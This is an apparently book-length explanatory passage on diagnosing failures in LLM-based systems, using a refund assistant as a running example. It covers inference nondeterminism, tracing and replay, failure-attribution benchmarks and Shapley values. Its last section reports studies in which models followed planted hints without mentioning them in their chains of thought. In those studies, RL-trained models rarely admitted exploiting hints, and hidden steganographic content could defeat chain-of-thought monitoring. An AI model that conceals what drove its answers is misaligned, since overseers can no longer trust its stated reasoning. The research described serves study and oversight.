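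Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would do the same thing again. But a user can't see or control how busy the server is, so for her the load is effectively another source of randomness. Mixture-of-experts models can depend on the batch in a second way. Each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that limits on their capacity can make the choice of sub-network depend on the other requests in the batch.

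A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, because the highest-scoring token is well ahead of the others. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server under load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further stretches of agreement.

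Thinking Machines Lab prompted the open-weight model Qwen3-235B with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the answers give Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences arose later in the answers.

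In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. A company that looked only at average accuracy would not notice that, for about one problem in forty, whether the model got it right could depend on how many other people were using the server.

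Rounding probably did not cause the wrongful refund refusal. The prompt contained "14 days" and the purchase was 20 days old, so the two possible decisions should not have been close. Rounding is a more plausible explanation when the rule is vague, such as a policy that allows late refunds in "exceptional circumstances".

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to use kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. Xin and colleagues define the goal, batch invariance, using a function F much like the one above. A system is batch-invariant when F gives the same output, bit for bit, for every b, where b stands for the other requests on the server.

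The remedy slows the system down. On one GPU with a smaller model, the serving program vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers in its normal mode. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. Less than two weeks after the article appeared, the team behind a rival program, SGLang, described its own version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that version's slowdown at about 34%.

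A shared server can make the slowdown worse. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens with the fast kernels, rechecks them in a fixed order before the user sees them, and rolls back if any differ. More than half of the requests needed no rollback.

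Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the batch instead. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels did, but it is a poor choice for a server with few users because most of the computation then goes into padding.

Xin and colleagues traced the problem to the software that chooses between kernels. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant individually, but the software switches between them as the load changes. When the researchers held constant the few values that determine the choice, the delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal. In the same tests, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal.

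Reading the source code doesn't reveal which kernels will give identical results. In one case, 18 configurations gave identical results. In another, changing the width of the blocks a kernel works in altered 31 of 32 output values. Only measurement could distinguish the two cases. So even if all the serving software were published, a reader could not always predict whether a change in load would alter a model's output.

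Repeatability is also harder to achieve than the 2025 article suggests. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a program on one type of NVIDIA machine that matched its own previous run at only 30% of positions. One library's attention kernel caused the mismatch, and the runs matched completely when it was turned off. So the claim that the same batch always gives the same result holds for most software but not all.

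Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes. They varied the batch, how the server splits a long prompt, whether it reads or generates a piece of text, and whether it reuses saved work from an earlier request. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, the modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons in every category, and when vLLM split the prompt differently, none of the 90 pairs matched. Qin and colleagues say these results aren't necessarily bugs, since the modes may never have been meant to cover every variation. Their own engine, which has a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but runs more slowly than the normal modes.

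Model developers have also become interested in repeatable output. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, partly to make debugging easier. Customers still cannot assume that output will be repeatable. In vLLM, an operator has to switch batch invariance on, and the documentation page *Batch Invariance* labels the feature as beta, warns that it may reduce performance, and lists the models on which the developers have tested it.

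These guarantees also assume that the rest of the environment stays the same. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can alter responses, and reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of thought. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) discusses two implementations that each reproduce their own results exactly but give different results from each other. Someone who wants to reproduce an old run therefore needs to know which machine and software versions produced it.

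Deterministic inference helps an investigator mainly by removing server load from the list of unknowns. It doesn't supply the other missing inputs. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still give wrong outputs. For example, a deterministic refund assistant that keeps receiving last year's policy will wrongly refuse every customer who writes on day 20.

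### What the code does settle

Reading the code tells the reader the value of c but not the values of the other seven arguments. This gives the reader a set of possible outcomes, which can be very useful if the published code is the code the operator runs.

Published code can show which paths a run could have taken. The refund program has only two, payment and refusal, so if a customer received half her money, the assistant cannot have decided that alone, and she has reason to ask whether a member of staff stepped in. X's release shows that a spam label from Grok can remove a post from the timeline, which readers could otherwise only guess.

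A reader can also sometimes use the code to rule things out. X's program limits the weight for a predicted user report to between −20,000 and 0, so the prediction that a viewer will report a post can lower the post's score but never raise it, whatever value X has chosen. No post older than 48 hours can get through the main ranking pipeline, so if one appears in a timeline, it must have come by another route, perhaps the video carousel.

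Conclusions drawn from published code apply only to what was released. For example, Grok can label a post's political leaning, but according to comments in the code, the label is only for metrics. Bekavac and Mayer found that no filter, correction factor or model input in the release uses it. This is good evidence that X's published ranking code doesn't use the label to favour one side. But another setting lets the system log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served to each viewer, and readers can't tell from the release what else at X might read those logs.

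Finally, an investigator can use the code to work out what to ask for. For each dead end, Bekavac and Mayer give the question that the missing item would answer. To learn whether the blue checkmark raises a post's score, they would ask X to score matched posts with the checkmark status switched on and off. This is far more precise than a demand for "the algorithm", and European law gives vetted researchers a way to make such requests. In the refund case, the code shows that the assistant bases its decision on whatever policy text the lookup returns, so the customer should ask the shop for the text the lookup returned on day 20.

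## Recording a run and finding faults from the model's inputs and outputs

The shop can show the customer the policy text from day 20 only if its software kept a copy at the time. Staff may have changed the policy folder by the time someone opens it a week later. So the shop has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

### What a trace must contain

A trace is enough for finding faults if it lets an engineer see what entered and left each component and rerun any component on the same input. A log of customers' messages and the assistant's replies is far from enough.

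| What to record | In the refund run | The problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Component versions | The program's version, the model requested and the model the vendor reported | The engineer may test a version that never handled the request |
| Configuration | "Fetch one policy text" | Nobody can tell why the lookup returned one document and not three |
| Fetched documents | The policy text, with its file name and date | The document may have changed or disappeared |
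| Exact assembled prompt | Everything the program sent to the model | Nobody can tell whether the model had the right information |
| Tool calls and results | Any request to the payment service, and its answer | A failed payment looks like a refusal |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, and the seed if there is one | A repeat of the call may run under different conditions |
| Raw model output | The text as the model produced it | A fault in the program that reads the text looks like a fault in the model |
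| Later processing | The decision the program extracted, and the reply it sent | The engineer can't see where a good answer went wrong |
| Human actions | A staff member's override, or an edit to the policy folder | The assistant gets the blame for a person's decision |
| Times | The start and end of each step | Nobody can match the run to the policy in force that day |

The exact prompt matters most, and engineers can easily believe they have recorded it when they haven't. A program usually builds a prompt from a template, and engineers may store only the template and the values that went into it. If the program also shortens long documents to fit a limit, they can't tell from those records that the program cut the sentence about the 30 days.

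In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the inputs help in finding faults. They collected 220 failed runs from three AI agent systems, using a small program that copied every request to the underlying language models and every response. Each trace includes the agents' instructions and tools, the complete input and output of each step, and any raw logs of tool calls. Given the full trace, a language model identified the step responsible for the failure in about 30% of runs. Given only the outputs, without the inputs or the descriptions of the system, it did so in 17%.

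### Spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

Engineers usually store a trace as a set of nested spans. A span records one piece of work, such as a lookup, with its start time, end time and details. The span for the whole refund request contains a span for the policy lookup and another for the model call. If the lookup searches two folders, each search can have its own span. On a server that handles many customers at once, the nesting shows which lookup belonged to which request.

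OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for such records, so that one company's tools can read traces from another company's program. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that the name of a model call's span should consist of the operation and the requested model. The span should normally also be labeled as a call to an outside service, though a program that runs the model itself may label the call as internal. According to the database company Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI also cover document retrieval and the steps of agents and workflows.

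By default, the spans do not include the messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* define an event that holds the chat history and parameters of a model call, but developers have to opt in to it, and they can store it separately from the trace. Greptime warns that one line of code turns on tracing for OpenAI's Python library, but not the recording of prompts and answers. A shop could therefore install standard tools, see the duration and token count of every model call, and discover after a complaint that it has no copy of the prompt. The default is reasonable because prompts can contain personal data, but it leaves out the part of the trace that an engineer needs most.

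The conventions are also unfinished, and OpenTelemetry still gives them the status "Development". Under its rules, tools that already follow version 1.36 or earlier should keep doing so unless the developer switches on the latest experimental version. So two teams that use OpenTelemetry may record the same model call under different names. The software vendor TrueFoundry reports that the conventions now have their own repository, and advises developers to keep track of which version they use.

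### Seeing the exact prompt

The advice to look at the exact prompt goes back at least to February 2024, when the engineer Hamel Husain published *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, a post on frameworks, which are libraries that write or rewrite prompts for a developer. Husain (2024) complains that it was often hard to find out what text these libraries finally sent to the model. He didn't want to study each library's source code, so he ran mitmproxy, a free program that logs the traffic between a computer and the internet, and read the requests.

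The library Guardrails, which checks that a model's output has a required structure, made two calls to answer a short question about what pet to get and what to name it. The first answer was cut off, so the library sent it back to the model with a request to correct it. Another library, Guidance, made seven calls to produce a plan for reading more books. Five of them asked for separate ideas, and four of the five ideas were to set aside time for reading each day. An experimental feature of the library LangChain used four calls on a simple puzzle about two water jugs, and one of its built-in prompts contained a typo. Husain had to see these calls before he could judge whether they were worth paying for.

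Other developers have since built interceptors for particular products. In *claude-trace*, the developer Simon Willison describes a tool by Mario Zechner that saves the requests and responses that the coding agent Claude Code exchanges with its model. Because these interceptors capture only what leaves the machine, they can't show what a vendor adds to the prompt on its servers, or why a lookup chose one document over another.

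### The refund run as a trace

Suppose the customer bought the item on 1 September 2026 and asked for a refund on 21 September. The trace of the refused request might look like this, with full texts in place of the summaries:

| Span | Start | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund request | 10:14:02.0 | The customer's message and the purchase date | A refusal |
| 1.1 Policy lookup | 10:14:02.1 | The query "refund period"; a limit of one document | Last year's policy: "Refunds within 14 days of purchase" |
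| 1.2 Prompt building | 10:14:02.3 | The message, the dates and the policy text | The full prompt, with "14 days" and "20 days since purchase" |
| 1.3 Model call | 10:14:02.4 | That prompt; the model's name and version; temperature 0 | "REFUSE. The purchase was 20 days ago and the limit is 14." |
| 1.4 Reading the decision | 10:14:04.1 | The model's raw output | Refuse |
| 1.5 Sending the reply | 10:14:04.2 | Refuse | An email to the customer |

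Spans 1.1 to 1.5 belong to span 1. The trace has no span for a human action because no staff member intervened during the run.

### Finding the first faulty component

An engineer can use the trace to find the fault in five steps:

1. Work out what the outcome should have been, using something outside the trace. Here it is the shop's current policy, which allows 30 days.
2. Read the spans in order. For each component, check whether its input was right and whether its output was right for that input. Stop at the first component that turned a right input into a wrong output.
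3. Change one thing in that component.
4. Replay the run.
5. Compare the new trace with the old one span by span, as well as comparing the final replies.

In this run, the lookup received a sensible query but returned a policy that was no longer in force, so the fault is in the lookup. The model received "14 days" and "20 days since purchase", so it was right to refuse. An engineer who started by rewriting the prompt or trying another model would be changing a part that worked.

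The engineer can locate the fault more precisely if the trace divides the system into smaller parts. The lookup's search might contain a bug, or it might work as designed on a folder where someone added the new policy and forgot to remove the old one. The engineer could tell which by checking a record of changes to the folder. The shop could then delete the old file, which would fix the problem until someone made the same mistake again, or add the missing date check to the program.

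The engineer should try one of these repairs at a time. If she deletes the file and rewords the prompt at the same time, and the assistant then approves the refund, she won't know whether the new wording helped. She may keep a change that is useless or causes trouble with other requests.

### Replaying with stored or fresh outputs

In a replay with stored outputs, the program runs again, but each call to the model returns the text saved in the trace. This tests the program around the model. Suppose the model had written "There is no reason to refuse", and the program had sent a refusal because it searches the text for the word "refuse". The engineer could correct the search and replay the same stored text. One replay would be enough to check the correction, provided the rest of the program behaves the same way each time.

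Stored outputs also let developers run tests without a live model. Willison needed an automated test for a command-line tool but didn't want it to reveal his OpenAI access key, so he used a dummy service that imitated OpenAI's. *asgi-replay* describes a small program that came out of this work, which records the traffic to a service and can play it back later.

A stored output is the model's answer to one particular prompt, so it stops being useful once the prompt changes. If the engineer repairs the lookup and replays the refund run, the new prompt will contain "30 days", but the replay will still end in a refusal because the stored output is "REFUSE". She can use the replay to check that the lookup and the prompt are now right, but she needs a fresh call to find out how the model responds to the new prompt.

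Whichever outputs she uses, she should replace the payment and email services with dummies, or the replay may pay a customer twice.

Fresh calls need repetition, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model still wrongly refuses a share p of such requests after a repair. If the calls are independent, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row anyway is

(1 − p)ⁿ

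If the error rate p is still 10%, ten correct answers in a row happen about 35% of the time, so they are weak evidence that the fault has gone. The engineer needs 29 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and 299 to rule out a 1% error rate with the same confidence. She should also repeat the old prompt several times, because one recorded refusal doesn't show how often that prompt led to a refusal. If it did so only half the time before the repair, a single approval afterwards could easily be luck.

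### When the prompt was right

In the second version of the case, the lookup returns this year's policy. The prompt contains "Refunds within 30 days of purchase" and "20 days since purchase", and the model still outputs "REFUSE".

Before blaming the model, the engineer should read the rest of the prompt. It might contain an instruction left over from last year, such as "Never refund a purchase after 14 days". In that case the prompt was wrong after all, and the fault lies with whoever maintains the instructions. If she finds no such error, the model call is the first component that turned a right input into a wrong output.

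The model call includes the sampling settings, so she should next send the recorded prompt 20 or more times with the recorded settings. If the model refuses only once and the temperature is high, the refusal was probably due to chance, and lowering the temperature may be enough. If it refuses 18 times, she needs a bigger change, and she has three obvious options.

She could reword the prompt, for example by adding "The customer is within the refund period if the number of days since purchase is 30 or less." This takes little work, but new wording can affect other requests, so she should test it on past requests, including some that the shop was right to refuse.

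She could put the check in code. The program already has both dates, so it can calculate 20 ≤ 30 and approve the refund without calling the model. This is the most reliable of the three options for a fixed time limit, and the shop may not have needed a language model for that job. It wouldn't work for a policy that allows late refunds in "exceptional circumstances", because a person or a model has to interpret that phrase.

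Or she could switch to another model, after sending it the recorded prompts and comparing its answers with the right ones. The new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't.

Any of these repairs could get the customer her money, but the engineer still wouldn't know why the first model refused. She could learn more by varying the prompt. If the refusals stop when she removes the words "sale item" from the customer's message, those words evidently matter. She would then know which inputs lead to a refusal, but not what happens inside the model between input and output.

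### How hard faults are to find

The refund run has five components and one fault, but an AI agent can take a hundred steps, and several agents may work on one task by passing messages. Researchers call the search for the step that caused a failure "failure attribution", and they have tried to automate it with language models.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. They define a decisive error much as an engineer would in the refund case. Let τ be the failed run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Let Z be 1 for failure and 0 for success. The responsible step is then

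t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

which is the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or roughly 27 minutes on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the log to narrow down where the mistake was. Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while going step by step was best for naming the step, with only 14.2%. On the shorter logs, reading the whole log found the step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

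Knowing the right answer to the task also helped. On the shorter logs, the step-by-step method found the responsible step 25.5% of the time with the answer and 15.3% without it. This is a reason to settle the right outcome before reading the trace. Even the weak methods were somewhat useful across many runs, since all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors in one well-known system. A company could use them to decide which component to examine first, but not to tell a customer what happened in her case.

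*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model has to find all the errors in a trace. The benchmark has 148 traces in OpenTelemetry format, from agents that looked up information or fixed software bugs, and annotators marked 841 errors in them. The strictest measure, joint accuracy, gives credit only if the model names both the right span and the right kind of error. By that measure, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the information traces and 5% on the software traces. The software traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

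Scores have risen considerably since then. The table below shows the share of Who&When failures where each method found the exact step. The short traces average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

| Source | Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, step by step, without the right answer | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| *FALAT*, June 2026 | A search that follows dependencies between steps | 46.0% | 29.1% |
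| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, October 2026 | Scores from a small model's internal activity | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Best recent models, with a plain prompt | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Terra had the best score on short traces and Opus 4.8 on long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 long traces, so a single long trace would change the long-trace score by more than three points. The studies also differ in which traces they tested and what they told the model, so small differences between the rows are meaningless.

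*FALAT* (2026) argues that a larger model alone does not reliably solve the problem, and Zheng and colleagues likewise see no clear trend with size. Their own results don't entirely support this, because better models do seem to help. On short traces, the five recent commercial models scored between 43% and 52%, while none of the seven small open models scored above 24% with any of the prompts.

Method matters too, and the clearest evidence comes from TRAIL. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 whole traces and got a joint accuracy of 14.6% on the information traces and 1.4% on the software traces. When they used the same model to judge each span separately, with further checks on the run as a whole, the figures rose to 61.6% and 63.8%. These are the best TRAIL results among the studies discussed here, but they call for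 caution because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and because their measure doesn't penalize missed errors. They define joint accuracy as the share of reported errors that match an annotated one.

High scores can also reflect weaknesses in the benchmarks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, that can give away the answer without any real checking across steps. The mix of failures in the AFTraj benchmark determined which method ranked first, and the Aegis benchmark used a lenient measure. These weaknesses affect how to interpret *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the best accuracy on four benchmarks, including Who&When Pro and a version of AFTraj. Its gains of 5.7 and 9.2 percentage points over the strongest rival on the original Who&When don't depend on those two benchmarks.

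As of October 2026, automatic tools find the exact step at fault in roughly half of short failed runs and a smaller share of long ones. An engineer can use such a tool to decide where to look first, but should confirm its suggestion with a replay. Chen and colleagues built an investigator that does both automatically. It proposes likely steps, then tests them by re-running the system from those points. Adding these tests raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, perhaps because a replay can only test steps the investigator has already proposed.

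### Where traces fail

The simplest failure is a missing record. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full prompts they received, and Chen and colleagues judge that at least 21% of its cases can't be reliably attributed from such logs. Similarly, if the shop in the refund case had kept only the model's one-word decision, the two versions would look identical, and the engineer couldn't tell whether to repair the lookup or the model call.

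A record can also be incomplete without it being obvious. If the logging software keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each prompt, and the policy text comes after a long set of instructions, the trace will appear to contain the prompt but will be missing the policy text. Text alone may not be enough, since some agents work from pictures. *DeFA* (2026) tested failure attribution on 100 runs that involved images or video, keeping each picture with the text of its step.

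Some faults are spread over several steps, and the most visible problem may come long after the original mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In one example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, and its later attempts to recover also go wrong. A tool that scores each step separately tends to pick one of these later steps as the mistake, because they look worse than the click.

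People can also disagree about which step was responsible. Suppose the shop adds a checker to reject outdated policies, and it lets last year's policy through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the lookup is responsible, because correcting it is the earliest change that would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. Both answers are sensible, and the shop should probably repair both components. Even with shared instructions, Chen and colleagues' annotators initially agreed on the responsible step at a level of only 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

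Other faults don't belong to any one step. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that had to find two figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. Checking each span separately revealed a badly formed tool call and the invented figures, but not that the agent had searched poorly and kept repeating itself. Checking the run as a whole revealed those two problems but missed the badly formed call.

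Finally, there may be too much to read. TRAIL's information traces average about 287,000 tokens, and the longest has 7.5 million. Annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, so one person could read about 14 in an eight-hour day. Software can reduce the reading. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter, DuoTrace, that removes irrelevant details before another tool looks for the fault. It raised that tool's accuracy at finding the faulty step by 8.1 percentage points, to 50.0%. But a filter can remove a line needed to find the fault, so the shop should filter a copy and keep the full trace.

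## Why inputs and outputs do not explain the model, and what does

The trace of the refund run showed that the lookup had fetched the wrong policy, but it does not record what happened inside the model between the prompt and the refusal. More traces may not help, since very different rules can produce identical ones.

### Two rules that fit the same log

Suppose the shop has a log of 1,000 requests from last year, when every prompt contained the sentence "Refunds within 14 days of purchase". The model approved every request made by day 14 and refused every later one. One rule that fits all 1,000 decisions is "refuse if the number of days exceeds the limit in the prompt". Another is "refuse if the number of days exceeds 14", which ignores the limit in the prompt.

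| Request | Policy text in the prompt | "Exceeds the limit in the text" | "Exceeds 14" | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 14 days | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Day 20 | 14 days | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Day 20 | 30 days | Approve | Refuse | No |

A million more requests under the old policy would not show which rule the model follows, because both rules give the same answer to all of them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. If the shop changed its policy, a model that followed the first rule would start approving day-20 requests as soon as the new text was in the prompt. A model that followed the second would keep refusing them, as the model did in the second version of the refund case.

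The engineer can find out sooner by taking a recorded day-20 prompt, changing only "14" to "30", and sending it 20 times. If the model approves, the second rule is wrong, and if it refuses, the first one is. The experiment works because it varies the policy text, which never changed in the log. But it doesn't prove the surviving rule. "Refuse if the number of days exceeds 45 or the limit in the text, whichever is smaller" would also pass, and she would need something like a day-50 request under a 60-day policy to detect it.

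Even if she ran enough tests to be confident of the first rule, more than one kind of computation could produce it. The model might pick out the two numbers and compare them. Or it might have been trained on so many refund disputes that "20 days" near "within 14 days" leads directly to a refusal, without any general method of comparing numbers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas and then find the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Someone who sees only the prompt and the answer can only guess which. The researchers examined the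 model's internals and found evidence that it was doing both at once.

### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution goes a little further without examining the model's internals. It scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One prominent method uses the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. In the refund case, the players are the day count and the policy text in the prompt, and the winnings are the probability that the model refuses.

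Suppose the engineer sends four versions of the prompt many times each and gets these results:

| Facts in the prompt | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Day count only | 0.3 |
| Policy text only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The policy text adds 0.1 if it goes in first and 0.6 if the day count is already there, so its contribution depends on the order. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For a fact i among n facts, with v(S) as the probability of refusal when the prompt contains the set of facts S, it is

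φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With two facts there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

day count: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.2)] = 0.45

policy text: ½ × [(0.2 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.35

The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Much of the method's appeal is that it assigns all of the change to particular facts. But the values do not establish that the day count was the main reason for the refusal and the policy text a slightly smaller one.

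The numbers don't support that. Another model might refuse with probability 0.1 given neither fact, 0.55 given the day count alone, 0.45 given the policy alone and 0.9 given both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.45 and 0.35. But in this model each fact adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so there is no sign that the model compares them. In the first model, each fact has little effect alone, but the two have a large effect together, as one would expect if the model compared them. Averaging removes this difference, so the engineer would have learned more from the four probabilities she started with.

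The customer also can't use the values to work out what would have happened under the current policy, because none of the four prompts contained "30 days". The engineer compared prompts with the policy text to prompts without it, and a model might refuse more often simply because the prompt contains a policy, whatever that policy says. The value of 0.35 is evidence that the model doesn't ignore the text entirely, but only the experiment with the changed number shows whether the limit in the text makes a difference.

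Two papers raise more general objections. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve doesn't match what people use them for, and that the results fall short of what people expect from an explanation. It recommends the method only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exactly computed values can mislead, because for some functions a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction gets a nonzero value and a relevant one gets zero. A relevant fact could get zero if, for example, mentioning damage raises the probability of refusal by 0.3 when the customer sends no photo and lowers it by 0.3 when she does. The average is zero, although the mention changes the probability in both cases.

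The computation needed for the exact calculation also grows quickly, because each added fact doubles the number of prompt versions. Two facts need four versions, and 20 facts need 1,048,576. In practice people approximate, which adds another source of error.

### The reason the model writes down

The model's own text is an easier place to look for an explanation. The trace of the refund run contains the output "REFUSE. The purchase was 20 days ago and the limit is 14." The model wrote the reason after the decision, so the written reason cannot have influenced the decision, though both may have come from the same calculation.

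If the shop had asked for reasoning first, the text would have been a chain of thought that could have influenced the decision, because the model takes in everything it has written so far when it chooses the next token. Someone would have to test whether it did, and until then the chain of thought is only another recorded output.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) disputes the common assumption that a chain of thought makes a model interpretable. It examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated the chain this way. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

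*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can fail to describe the model's computation, each of which needs its own test.

| Failure | What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation after the fact | The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification | Plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
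| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't describe it | Damage or remove parts of the text and check whether performance falls as expected |
| Hidden content (steganography) | The exact choice of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning and check whether performance falls |

Researchers have used the first test most. Its best-known example is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Some prompts presented an answer as one that an expert favoured or that the model had chosen before. In others, a visual pattern made the right option stand out, or the answer appeared in the question's metadata,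 in code that seemed to be the grading program, or in information that someone had obtained without permission.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain is not a sign of honesty. The Anthropic researchers also found that models that had learned to exploit such hints through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

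Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases on average, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. The kind of hint had a larger effect. Models acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time and stolen answers 79.4% of the time.

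These rates are much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the vendor may have updated the model, and the new judge was more lenient about what counted as an acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same answers raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young also asked each question without a hint only once, so a few of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint. The safest conclusion is that all of these models sometimes follow a hint without mentioning it.

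The problem also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the argument produced the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better overall but still failed sometimes.

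### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests do not distinguish an incomplete chain of thought from a false one. A model does many calculations in parallel, and a few sentences cannot report them all, so a chain may leave out a hint without being false.

They tested three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and first reproduced the earlier finding that most chains fail the hint test, with at least 80% judged unfaithful. Then they applied other tests to the same chains. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. For some combinations of model and hint, this changed the answer in 20% to 40% of cases, so the model had been relying on the text in those cases. In another, they made the model unlearn individual steps of the reasoning. For one model, at least half of the chains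 they could examine this way contained a step that affected the answer.

They also gave the models repeated attempts and measured faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual patterns.

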